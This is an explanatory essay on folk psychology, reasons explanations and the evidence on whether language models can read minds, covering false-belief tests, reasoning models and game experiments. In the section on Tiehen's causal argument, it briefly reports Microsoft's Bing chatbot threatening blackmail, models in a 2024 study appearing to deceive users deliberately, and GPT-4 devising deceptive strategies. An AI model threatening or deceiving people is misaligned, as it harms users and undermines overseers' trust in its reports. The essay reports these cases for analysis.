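# Explaining AI Systems by Beliefs and Reasons, and Whether They Can Read Minds

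## Folk psychology, mind-reading and explanation by reasons

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of making sense of behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states. Someone who sees a neighbour stop at the gate and turn back, and supposes she thinks she has left her keys inside, is using folk psychology. Moral, legal, educational and clinical practices all seem to rest on it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, substantially revised November 2025). People now describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the same vocabulary, saying that a model "thinks" the user is a child or "refused because" the request looked dangerous. Whether such descriptions are true depends on what they imply when applied to human beings, and philosophers disagree about that.

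A clerk in a town licensing office refuses an application for a market stall. The rules require proof of address no more than three months old, and the refusal letter cites the applicant's electricity bill, which is four months old. But the clerk lets most old bills pass. He refused this one because he recognised the applicant as the man who complained about him last year, and he wanted revenge. It was also ten to five, and he might have let the grudge go if he hadn't skipped lunch.

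The causes of the refusal include everything that helped to bring it about, including the clerk's hunger and his grudge. But the clerk did not consider his hunger a reason to refuse. His motivating reason, the consideration he acted on, was that a refusal would get back at the applicant. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. The old bill is a normative reason to refuse, though perhaps a weak one. If the file also held a tenancy agreement signed last week, that was a normative reason to approve, even if the clerk never saw it. The stated reason is the one given in the letter. Every sentence of the letter may be true, since the bill is too old and the rule exists, but the letter still gives the applicant a false idea of why he was refused a stall.

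The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* ties normative reasons, roughly, to the judgement of a well-informed and impartial observer, and motivating reasons to what the agent takes to favour the action and acts on. An agent can have either kind without the other. In *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit (1997) imagines someone who jumps into a canal because of a belief that only seems to provide a reason to jump. The jumper has a motivating reason but no normative one. If the canal is frozen and the jumper has not noticed, there is also a normative reason against jumping, but it does not motivate the jumper.

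A reasons explanation cites the consideration the agent acted on. The clerk's letter has the form of a reasons explanation but isn't one.

### What mind-reading takes

Suppose a colleague at the next desk sees the applicant's name and predicts the refusal. She may do so by mind-reading, which means attributing mental states and their contents to another agent to predict or explain what it does. Psychologists more often call this theory of mind. Spaulding, in *What is Mindreading?*, avoids that name because it seems to imply that people do it by theorising, which is disputed.

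On the standard interpretation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mind-reading has three minimal conditions. The mind-reader must represent and attribute attitudes, at least belief and desire. She must also represent and attribute their contents, meaning what the other person believes or wants. Finally, she must understand how the attitudes interrelate. A clerk's colleague who thinks only "he is in one of his moods" has attributed a state with no particular content. If she thinks "he believes that this is the man who complained", she has attributed an attitude and a content, but she cannot predict what he will do until she adds that he wants revenge and sees that the belief and desire together would lead him to refuse. Understanding this connection also helps her predict what will happen when something changes. If someone tells the clerk that he has mixed the applicant up with a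 cousin, she should expect him to stop refusing but still want revenge.

Under weaker versions of these conditions, an animal that keeps track of what others see or want but has no notion of belief might still count as a limited mind-reader.

Andrews (2012), in *Do Apes Read Minds?*, argues that philosophers have put far too much emphasis on belief and desire. People also rely on mood, personality, past behaviour, social role and group membership, and they use folk psychology to justify and coordinate conduct as well as to predict it. This makes mind-reading hard to test, because someone can predict behaviour correctly without thinking about beliefs. A colleague may foresee a clerk's refusal simply because the clerk refuses most things after half past four. Andrews holds that such predictions are possible even where the other person's belief is false. Researchers on animal minds have faced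 this problem for decades. However well a chimpanzee anticipates a rival, a sceptic can propose that it has learned a rule about rivals' behaviour and attributes no mental states to them. A sceptic can raise the same doubt about a machine that gives a right answer.

Researchers also disagree about how people read minds when they do. Theory theorists hold that people apply a body of principles about how perceptions, beliefs, desires and actions are related, and infer the hidden states that would produce the behaviour they see. A typical principle would be that people do what they believe will get them what they want, other things being equal. Theory theorists disagree about where the principles come from. Some posit a module, a mental device used only for mind-reading, which may be inborn. Alison Gopnik and others think that each child builds the theory and revises it on the evidence, as a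 scientist would. A more recent version replaces the fixed list of principles with flexible models that people adjust to the case.

Simulation theorists think most of this apparatus is unnecessary, because people can use their own minds to work out what another mind will do. In Alvin Goldman's version, the colleague first identifies the clerk's conduct as an action to be understood. She then feeds pretend beliefs and desires ("this is the man who complained", "I want revenge") into her own decision-making, which runs "off-line", without leading her to act. Finally, she attributes the result to the clerk, and only this step requires concepts such as belief. Goldman also gives theory some role, and hybrids of the two accounts are common.

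Daniel Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis holds instead that children learn the forms of reasons explanations by hearing and telling stories, with adults' help, in which characters act because of what they think and want. The structure of folk psychology lies in those stories, and no set of rules in the head has to match it. On this view, we explain the refusal by telling enough about the clerk, the complaint and the office to make it intelligible, which Hutto distinguishes from running a prediction backwards. He expects folk psychology to vary between cultures where storytelling varies. Søren Overgaard and John Michael object that a child who learns all this from stories may just have acquired a theory of mind that way.

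The choice between these accounts affects what one would look for in a machine that has learned from text. Such a system has no inborn module, and the Stanford entry traces any ability it has to read minds to regularities in language. A theory theorist would want to know whether the system has formed general principles while learning. Goldman would presumably ask whether it has any decision-making of its own that it could use to simulate someone else's, and Hutto whether stories help a learner much without the people who share them.

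### Acting because of a reason

None of this yet explains why the grudge, rather than the bill, is the clerk's motivating reason. Donald Davidson took up the general question in a 1963 essay that opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Many philosophers were then convinced that reasons could not be causes, as the survey *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts, and the essay did more than any other work to reverse that consensus.

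Davidson begins with what he calls a primary reason, which combines a "pro attitude" (such as a desire, a value or a sense of duty) towards actions of a certain kind with a belief that the particular action is of that kind. The clerk wants revenge on the man and believes that refusing him will achieve it. Such a pair explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. This is one action, but his wish for light explains it as flipping the switch, not as alerting the prowler. Similarly, the grudge explains why the clerk refused the man but not why he cost the town a stall fee, though he did both in one act.

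A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, and still not have done it for that reason. The clerk had some respect for rules and knew that the bill was too old, so he had a second primary reason for refusing. Both reasons make the refusal reasonable in his eyes, so something else must make the grudge the reason he acted on. Davidson proposes that "because" means here what it means elsewhere, so that the primary reason for an action is its cause. He claims that no rival has explained the "because" at all, but not that he has proved his own account.

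His opponents objected that causes seem to need laws, and nobody knows a law by which grudges produce refusals. Davidson answers that someone can see that a rock broke a window without knowing which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the two events, but it may be a law of physics or neurology stated without words like "grudge". Another objection was that people know their own reasons without evidence, whereas nobody knows a cause that way. Davidson grants that they seldom need evidence but denies that this makes them infallible. Someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, may be wrong about which motive made him do it. So the clerk need not be lying, since he may sincerely believe that he refused because of the bill.

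A belief and a desire can cause the movement they make reasonable without the person acting intentionally. Davidson gave an example in 1973. A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also occur outside the agent. In an example of Daniel Bennett's, a gunman misses his victim, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. Davidson concluded that reasons must cause an action in the right way, but he despaired of specifying what that way is, although in 1963 he had expected to do so without circularity.

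An older tradition, with roots in Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle, holds that giving reasons explains an action by showing that it makes sense from the agent's point of view. For Ryle, believing something means being disposed to act, think and feel accordingly in many different situations. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, defends this view with the example of a niece who freely confesses to her mother that she has done something wrong. We can explain the confession, without making any claim about the mechanisms in her head, by saying that she believes her mother loves her unconditionally. The confession then fits with the rest of her life, since she tells her mother everything important and feels safe with her.

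Davidson agreed that every reasons explanation shows that there was, from the agent's point of view, something to be said for the action. But he denied that fitting the action into a pattern settles which reason the agent acted on. Suppose a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal, knows how, and raises his arm. Everything in the scene fits with his signaling, but he may have raised his arm to wave to a friend.

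Curry replies with Ned Hall's distinction between two kinds of cause. An action depends on a belief if it would not have happened without the belief, and a belief produces an action if it is a working part of the mechanism that generated the action. Ryle could accept dependence, for example that the niece would not have confessed if she had not believed in her mother's love. Curry argues that dependence is enough for a belief to uniquely explain an action. He adds that psychologists who cite Davidson for the stronger claim, that ordinary people think of beliefs as producing behaviour, have no evidence for it.

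Both camps can accept that taking away the motivating reason will usually take away the action too, and an experimenter can check this without first settling what beliefs are. But the check can miss a real reason or pick out a false one. Davidson notes that a person may do of his own free will what other causes would have made him do anyway. If the clerk refused an application out of spite, but his supervisor was about to order the refusal of every application with an old bill, removing the clerk's grudge would have changed nothing. Conversely, if giving the clerk lunch stopped him from refusing, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that hunger had been his reason. The older tradition better explains why it was not, since nothing about hunger made refusing look like a good idea to him.

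### Strong and weak commitments about inner states

Dependence does not settle what, if anything, must be inside the clerk for him to believe that this is the man who complained. On the strong reading, which Jerry Fodor defended, the colleague who says he believes this implies that he has an inner state with that content and that this state helped cause the refusal. If brain science showed that there are no such states, she would be wrong, and so would everyone who talks as she does. Paul Churchland accepts the strong reading and expects that outcome, so he concludes that folk psychology is a false theory.

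Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the best-known weak reading. Someone who takes the stance predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They work out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predict that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. People do this when they say that a chess program wants to protect its queen, and the prediction is often right, although they know nothing about the code. For Dennett, these beliefs are about as real as centres of gravity, which are useful in calculations although nobody expects to find one by opening an object up. The stance justifies such attributions only as far as they help with prediction, and it often leaves no fact of the matter about exactly which belief a system has.

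Each of the two readings has a later version in the debate about language models. Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its behavior well enough. Representationalism also requires an inner state with the right content and causal role.

We should not hold machines to a standard that people often fail to meet. Peter Carruthers, whose *Explaining Our Actions* (2025) the Stanford entry discusses, argues that beliefs and desires are a poor model for habits, fast skilled performances and many emotional reactions. A clerk stamping his two-hundredth form of the day may have no reason for that stamp beyond getting through the pile.

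### Classifiers, language models, chains of thought and probes

Now suppose the town replaces the clerk with software. The simplest option is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Its builders collect thousands of old applications with their outcomes, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match those outcomes as closely as possible. The program then computes a score for each new application, and a score below some cut-off means refusal. It outputs a category or a number but doesn't write a letter.

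Training adjusts the numbers in a language model, a very large network, until it predicts well how passages of text continue. To write, the model computes which words or fragments are likely to come next, adds one to the text, and repeats. Further training turns this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. If the town asks it for a decision on the stall and then for an explanation, it produces the explanation in the same way, by continuing the text. This process doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches what led to the decision.

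A chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. Since each new word depends on the words before it, this text can help produce the answer, much as jottings do in long division. It can also leave out what influenced the answer, as the clerk's letter did.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the lists of numbers each layer of another model computes as it processes text. When a language model is processing a story, for example, researchers can test whether a probe can detect from these numbers alone whether a character knows where the keys are. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain that information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to alter the numbers and check whether the output changes as they would expect.

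### Five questions for any output

The disputes about the clerk come down to five questions, which apply equally to a person and to a piece of software.

1. Is there a state with content? The clerk believed that this was the man who complained. On the strong reading there must be something inside the system that carries such a content, and on the weak reading a stable pattern of behaviour will do.

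2. Did that state make the difference? The test is to change it, hold everything else fixed and see whether the output changes. A backup cause can hide a real influence, and the climber's case is a warning that a real influence can still be of the wrong kind.

3. Did it count in favour of the output from the system's own point of view? The clerk's hunger made a difference and counted for nothing in his eyes. With a classifier it is not obvious that there is a point of view from which anything could count.

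4. Can the system answer further why-questions? The applicant can ask the clerk why the age of a bill matters, and why his neighbour's old bill did not. People often learn one another's reasons simply by asking, and a clerk who gives a reason also binds himself to some extent in the next case. Answers that contradict one another, or contradict what he does next, count against the reason he stated.

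5. Who answers? Answerability is the position of someone whom others can rightly ask for the reasons behind an outcome. The clerk holds it for his refusal, and his supervisor may hold it too. When software refuses the stall, the candidates are the company that built it, the town that bought it and the official whose name is on the letter, and none of them can truthfully say more than they know about what moved the score.

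## False-belief stories given to language models

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 to find out at what age children understand that other people can be wrong. A child hears a story in which a character believes something false, and then predicts what the character will do. Children usually begin to pass at about four. The task requires only words, so researchers could give it to language models almost unchanged.

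In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. John comes home not knowing that Mark moved the cat. The models had to complete the sentence "John thinks that the cat is in the", and the right answer is "basket". Psychologists call this an unexpected-transfer story.

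To reach the answer "basket" by thinking about John, a reader has to keep the cat's real place separate from the place where John believes it to be. She notices that John put the cat in the basket, that he was away when Mark moved it, and that nobody told him, so his belief has not changed. If the sentence is about where John will look, she must also assume that he wants the cat and that people look for things where they believe them to be. But a program could reach "basket" by a much simpler rule, such as always naming the place where the first character put the object, or always naming the place where the object is not. It may also have processed so many retellings of this famous story in training that the first container is the most likely next word.

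Kosinski's other kind of story has a mislabelled container. A bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see into it, reads the label and so believes that the bag holds chocolate. To work this out, a reader has to know that a label is evidence for someone who can read it, and that Sam has no better evidence. A program could get the same answer by repeating the word on the label.

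### Kosinski, Ullman and the human comparison

A language model's answer to such a story is a set of probabilities for the next word. Kosinski's best early results came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) reprints some of them. The model gave "basket" a probability of 98%, both for where John thinks the cat is and for where he will look. In the popcorn story, it gave "popcorn" 100% for what Sam sees on opening the bag and "chocolate" 99% for what she believes. Kosinski concluded that the model performed about as well as nine-year-olds. Kosinski, who accepted the tests, argued that psychologists now had to either accept their own tests and grant that language models have a theory of mind, or deny it and re-examine the tests.

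For the version Kosinski published in 2024, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks by hand, so that no model could have memorised them (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). He tested 11 models. GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5, solved 75% of the tasks. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) puts this at the level of six-year-olds.

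Ullman's reply to the first version tested the same model on the same stories, with a few words changed so that anyone who understood the original would give a different answer. In one story the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn whatever is on the label, but GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that she believed the bag was full of chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, and 97% when a friend she believes had told her about the popcorn. It was still 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself.

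GPT-3.5 also failed altered versions of the cat story. It still gave a high probability to John thinking the cat was where he had left it, both when the containers were see-through (94%) and when Mark had phoned to tell him about the move (97%). When Ullman asked where Mark thought the cat was, the model gave 99% to the basket, even though Mark had moved the cat out of it himself. This failure is especially hard to excuse, because a reader only has to notice which character the question is about, without knowing anything about plastic or telephones.

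Changes unrelated to minds also affected the results. Ullman at first reported that, in the transparent-bag story, the model also wrongly completed a sentence about which food Sam loves eating. He later traced this to an extra space in his text. Without the space, "popcorn" came out ahead, 58% to 36%.

Ullman argues against treating the failures on these eight altered stories as outliers among many successes. He compares the model to a machine that gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. We shouldn't conclude that this machine has learned 99% of multiplication, since a machine that had learned to multiply could handle the larger numbers. The comparison works only if people would pass the altered stories, which Ullman assumed.

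*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2 with people on several tests. Each model took each test in fifteen separate sessions, and 1,907 people took part over the whole study. On ordinary false-belief stories, including ones the researchers had newly written, both the models and the people were close to perfect. On altered stories like Ullman's, the GPT models did badly again, but the 757 people who took this part also failed on half of the alterations. Nobody infers from this that those people can't read minds, so the same failures in a model are weaker evidence than Ullman took them to be.

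Strachan and colleagues also doubt that a language model that scores as well as a person has achieved as much. The hard part for a person is setting aside her own knowledge of where the cat is. A language model has no body and perhaps no viewpoint of its own, so it may have nothing to set aside.

Their most instructive result came from a different test, in which someone gives offence by accident. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The test question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. LLaMA2 beat the human participants on this test and GPT-4 fell well short of them. But the correct answer in every story was that the speaker did not know, so a model that always answers "no" gets full marks. The researchers wrote new versions in which the speaker's words implied that she did know, or implied nothing either way. People's answers shifted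 accordingly, and so did GPT-4's, while LLaMA2's were much the same for both new versions. GPT-4 had usually lost marks by replying that the story did not settle the matter. When asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, it answered correctly every time.

### Reasoning models and newly written alterations

Those models answered straight away. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which produce a chain of thought first, by rewarding them for solving problems whose answers a program can check. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave four reasoning models (Claude, GPT-5, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek R1) a set of tests on which most models in 2023 had done worse than children aged seven to ten. Claude also took the tests with its reasoning switched off. Full marks required a correct answer and a correct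 explanation.

All the models got full marks on stories like the one about John's cat. On second-order stories, which are about what one character believes that another believes, only Grok-3-mini fell short of full marks, scoring 0.67 out of 1. The models also did well on stories about lies, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings. The lowest score in this group was 0.67, for Claude without reasoning on a double bluff. On long stories with up to five layers of who thinks what about whom, Claude answered all the questions correctly with reasoning and 92% of them without it.

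Ullman's stories are public, and newer models may have trained on them, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. In one, Jake finds a shoe box that has a Nike label and is full of toys. In another, Adu leaves a flower that Lin moves. The table gives the average score over the two questions for each alteration.

| Alteration | Claude | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | Grok-3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
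|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jake can see into the box | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Jake can't read the sign | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| A trusted friend has told Jake the contents | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Jake filled and labelled the box himself | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Lin moves the flower between see-through containers | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The flower is on the containers, not in them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
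| Lin phones Adu about the move | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust, meaning more reliable at reaching the right answer when a problem's wording makes it harder, but probably does not give them a new form of reasoning about minds. In one of their examples, Claude's answer without reasoning was that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, although he had just put toys into it. When they asked "Why?", the next answer reversed the first, explaining that Jake remembers what he put in. The researchers infer that the model could already solve the problem but did not reliably find the solution. They also rely on an earlier finding by Yue and colleagues, mostly about mathematics and programming, that training models to reason helps them find solutions they could already reach without it.

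Their experiments support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. They acknowledge that Claude with its reasoning off is not the model the reasoning version came from, and they cannot say how large the effect is. They also count a system as having a skill if it acts as though it does. So they are inferring from a pattern of scores that there is no new form of reasoning, without having observed what happens inside the model.

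Every model failed on two of the alterations. De Haan and colleagues suggest that one has to picture the scene to see that a flower on top of a suitcase is in plain view. Pi and colleagues (2025), whose work Keller and Eisenmann describe, give this some support. They found that many errors on Ullman's stories went away once the text spelled out what a transparent container implies for the person looking at it. The models could apparently handle the belief but had missed a fact about the scene. The new stories may also be flawed. In Ullman's story about the cat on the box, John looks around the room. Adu only enters the room, and the next sentence states that he doesn't know what happened. A careful reader might well answer that Adu will go first to where he left the flower. De Haan and colleagues tested no people, so we can't tell how many would.

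They also reproduce benchmark scores that Kim and colleagues collected in 2025 on slightly older models. These scores are mixed evidence of robustness. One benchmark uses conversations that some of the characters miss, and gives credit only if a model answers every question of a type correctly. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 44% on it, against 11% for GPT-4o, which does not reason first. But on a reworded collection of stories like the one about the cat, o1-preview correctly answered 100% of the questions about false beliefs and only 36% of those about true beliefs. More reasoning made this imbalance worse in o3-mini, another reasoning model. It scored 62.5% on false beliefs and 65.5% on true ones at the lowest reasoning setting, and 99.5% and 28.5% at the highest. o1 improved somewhat on true beliefs as it reasoned more. A model that finds a false belief in nearly every story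 has learned to answer as if there is one, and would score very highly on a test made up only of false beliefs.

### How far the statistics of language go

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of people's success on false-belief tasks a learner could match using only the statistics of language. They used 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because outsiders can't check what closed models such as GPT-5 were trained on or how their makers adjusted them afterwards.

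They used 192 short passages, made from 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. In every passage one character puts an object in a start location and another moves it to an end location. In half of the versions the first character is present and sees this, and in the other half she is away. The last sentence breaks off before the location, as in "John thinks the book is in the". For each model the researchers computed

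log P(start) − log P(end),

which is positive when the model gives the start location the higher probability. If a model is sensitive to what the character saw, this number should be higher when the character was away.

The number was reliably higher in 14 of the 41 models (34%). If a positive number counts as the answer "start" and a negative one as "end", the best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The 613 people who had completed the same passages in an earlier study were right about 82.7% of the time. Larger models did better, gaining about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Trott and colleagues also tried to predict people's answers from each model's probabilities. For every model, the prediction improved when they added whether the character had been present. People were therefore responding to something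 about the character's knowledge that the models' probabilities did not capture.

After the same story, people choose the start location more often when the sentence is "John thinks the book is in the" than when it is "John looks for the book in the", perhaps because speakers often use "thinks" for something doubtful or untrue. The models had the same bias, and the human effect fell almost exactly in the middle of theirs, so a learner could pick up this habit from text alone. The models also learned some sensitivity to who saw what, but less than people have, despite training on vastly more language than anyone hears in a lifetime. Trott and colleagues leave open whether people's greater sensitivity comes from experience of the physical world, from dealing with other people or from something inborn.

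These scores don't contradict the reasoning models' near-perfect ones, because the tests left out the strongest closed models and measured next-word probabilities without letting a model work through the story first.

### Tracking minds or tracking situations

In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, and researchers who study animals have argued ever since about what would count as an answer. Sceptics suggest that the animal has only learned a rule about behaviour. This is hard to rule out because nobody observes beliefs directly. A mind-reader has to infer them from where others were, what they faced and what they heard, and an animal could use a rule to predict behaviour from those same facts without considering beliefs. For the cat story, the rule might be that people look for a thing where it was when they were last in the room.

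Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, apply this history to Kosinski's work. They cite Morgan's Canon, the advice to explain an animal's behaviour by "lower" psychological faculties where possible, though they grant that it may lack justification. In practice, researchers on animals and children built their case gradually, through many experiments that each ruled out a simpler explanation. Pang and colleagues recommend the same for language models. They credit Kosinski with including control trials but want him to test other explanations, such as learning by association.

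The details of a control determine how much it rules out. The next table shows the answers that two shortcuts, "where John put the cat" and "where the cat is not", give for five versions of the cat story.

| Version | Right answer | Where John put the cat | Where the cat is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark moves the cat while John is out | basket | basket | basket |
| Mark moves a different object to the box instead | basket | basket | box |
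| John watches Mark move the cat | box | basket | basket |
| Mark phones John about the move | box | basket | basket |
| The question is about Mark | box | basket | basket |

Strachan and colleagues used the control in which the second character moves a different object. This control detects a model that names whichever place was mentioned last, and one that always names the place where the cat is not. But a model that always names the place where John put the cat would answer both the test story and the control correctly, so the near-perfect false-belief scores in their study don't rule out this shortcut. Trott and colleagues varied whether the character saw the move, and this does detect the shortcut.

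A sceptic can replace a failed shortcut with a better one. The rule about where the cat was when John was last in the room works for the version in which he watches, but not for the phone call. Adding an exception for phone calls doesn't help with Sam's friend, or with a label that Sam can't read. People can form a belief by seeing something, being told it, reading it or doing it themselves, and a reader who has the idea of belief can treat all of these alike. So the best of the written tests vary how the character learns something and keep the rest of the story as similar as possible. They also ask about every character, and include stories in which the character knows the truth or in which the text doesn't settle what the character believes. Running the same stories on people shows whether a model is failing where people succeed.

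This argument is weaker when applied to a language model than to a chimpanzee. It assumes that a mind is unlikely to contain a long list of separate rules, but a very large network trained on much of the internet may have room for one. Ullman has this worry, so he declined to provide a systematic generator of altered stories. Developers could train a model on its output until the model handled the whole range of examples, and no one would know any more about what the model had learned. Researchers have looked for other evidence in games against an opponent and in a model's internal states as it processes a story.

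### The argument from causes

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Tiehen argues that no score on false-belief tests could show that today's language models have a theory of mind. He starts from computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that two things go together and knowing what would happen if someone intervened.

Tiehen's example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on days when the local church had held prayers for rain within the past month than on other days, so P(rain | prayer) > P(rain). The economists who studied the records think drought explains this, since a long dry spell makes people pray and also tends to end in rain. If so, praying for rain tomorrow will not help. The probability of rain if someone intervenes to make the prayer happen, which Pearl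 writes P(rain | do(prayer)), is no higher than usual. But the records are equally consistent with the hypothesis that prayer causes rain. Pearl holds that no amount of data of this kind can decide between the two, and that a learner must bring its own causal assumptions.

Tiehen argues that language models can't understand causation, because they learn only which words tend to go together and nobody builds causal assumptions into them beforehand. Tiehen takes a theory of mind to be a causal theory, which includes principles such as "beliefs and desires together cause actions". Someone who doesn't understand causation can't understand those principles, and so has no concept of belief or desire. On this argument, language models therefore lack a theory of mind. Tiehen adds that to assert something, a speaker must intend the hearer to form a belief by recognising that very intention, so a model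 that gives a reason for its output has asserted nothing. Tiehen admits that models might be able to assert things on other accounts, which require only that a speaker express a belief.

Tiehen proposes that models pass false-belief tests by learning the statistics of words for mental states. A child never sees another person's pain and has to infer it as a hidden cause of crying. In the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" appears in the text just as "crying" does, so a model can learn how the two words go together without inferring anything hidden. Trott and colleagues' finding about "thinks" fits this proposal well. Their main finding fits less well, because they varied whether a character was present when the object moved. To explain it, Tiehen would have to extend his proposal to words for arriving and leaving, which would make it hard to distinguish from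 the general suspicion that models follow some pattern.

A defender of theory of mind in language models can dispute the premise about learning. The Murcia records contain only what happened, but a model's training text also includes reports of experiments, instructions, accidents and the statement that drought explains the prayers. Pearl's point about passive data doesn't show that a learner can't learn anything about causes from other people's accounts of interventions. Tiehen could reply that the model learns only how such accounts usually go. But that would be a doubt about whether text can teach the meaning of words, which Pearl's point about prayer and rain doesn't support. Reasoning models raise a further problem for the premise. Their training rewards or penalises their own outputs, so they learn partly from the results of what they do, although those results are only marks for answers.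 Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers are more optimistic than Pearl about causal reasoning in language models, but assumes Pearl's view to see what follows.

He also assumes that mind-reading works by a theory, and sets simulation theory aside. His conclusion about theory of mind therefore depends on both Pearl and the theory theory being right.

Tiehen also appeals to behaviour. He argues that theory of mind is extremely useful, so a model that had it should use it all the time to threaten, plead, lie and bargain in pursuit of its goals. He finds little sign of this. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened a philosopher with blackmail in 2023 but did not follow it up. Tiehen accepts that regular deception in pursuit of goals would count heavily against his view, and he cites as relevant a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which models appeared to deceive users deliberately.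 Keller and Eisenmann cite work by Hagendorff in which GPT-4 worked out deceptive strategies in invented scenarios, such as one with a burglar asking for information, although the researcher supplied the goal.

Even if a system never threatened or lied to anyone, that would be weak evidence that it lacks theory of mind. It might understand people well but have no goals that lying would serve, or its makers may have trained it not to lie. A more serious problem for Tiehen is that his explanation of the test scores would apply equally well to the behaviour he asks for. If the statistics of words can produce the right answer about Sally's marble, they can also produce a convincing lie, since novels and court reports are full of lies. He would then have no reason to treat a lie as better evidence of theory of mind than a correct answer, unless he could show that the model had produced the lie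 in a different way.

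## Games in which a model must anticipate an opponent

In a game, a model's prediction about its opponent earns points only if it is right and the model acts on it, whereas a story test just requires the model to answer a question, such as where John thinks the cat is. Researchers can also use an algorithm as the opponent in a game and control how deeply it anticipates the player.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, did this with 2,099 language-model agents and 251 people. Each agent is one run of a model through a game, so agents from the same model are near-copies. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as they stood in the second half of 2025.

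### The inspection game

The player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds. At the same time, an employer chooses whether to inspect. The table shows what the employee earns.

| | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Employee works | 50 | 0 |
| Employee shirks | 0 | 50 |

The employer prefers to inspect when the employee shirks and not when the employee works, so each side gains by predicting the other's choice. An employee who chooses by tossing a coin wins half of the rounds on average, whatever the employer does. If the employer inspects with probability x, the employee wins with probability ½x + ½(1 − x) = ½. Winning more often requires some ability to predict what the employer will do next.

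Researchers distinguish players by how many layers of expectation they consider. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent. A level-1 player forms a belief about what the opponent will do, and a level-2 player also considers what the opponent expects of her. In the experiment, the employer was a level-2 algorithm modelled on human play, though the researchers told the human participants they were playing against another person.

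### Three rules for learning to play

To work out how each group was playing, Sohail and colleagues compared its choices with three learning rules. Reward learning keeps a value V for each action and moves it towards the reward R that the action has just earned:

V(work) ← V(work) + η × (R − V(work))

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result shifts the value. The employer does not appear in this rule.

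Opponent tracking, which economists call fictitious play, keeps an estimate p of the probability that the employer will not inspect:

p ← p + η × (a − p)

Here a is 1 if the employer did not inspect in the round just played and 0 if he did. Working earns 50 × (1 − p) on average and shirking earns 50 × p, so working earns 50 − 100p more.

Influence play adds the effect of the employee's own behaviour on the employer:

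p ← p + η × (a − p) + κ × (w − q)

Here w is 1 if she has just worked and 0 if she has shirked, and q is her estimate of how likely the employer thought she was to work. If she works when he did not expect it, he will expect more work in future and inspect less. κ sets how much weight the rule gives this effect, and when κ is zero the rule is the same as opponent tracking. According to *The social brain*, a 2010 review, Hampton and colleagues developed this rule and found that it accounted for people's play better than the two simpler rules.

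Suppose that η is 0.3 and κ is 0.4, that both actions start with a value of 25, and that p and q start at 0.5. In the first round the employee works, the employer inspects, and the employee earns 50. Under reward learning, the value of working rises to 32.5 while shirking stays at 25, so she works again. Under opponent tracking, p falls to 0.35, which makes working better by 15, so she works again. Under influence play, the extra term adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which raises p from 0.35 to 0.55 and makes shirking better by 5, so she shirks. The extra term reflects that the employer has just seen her work and will probably relax.

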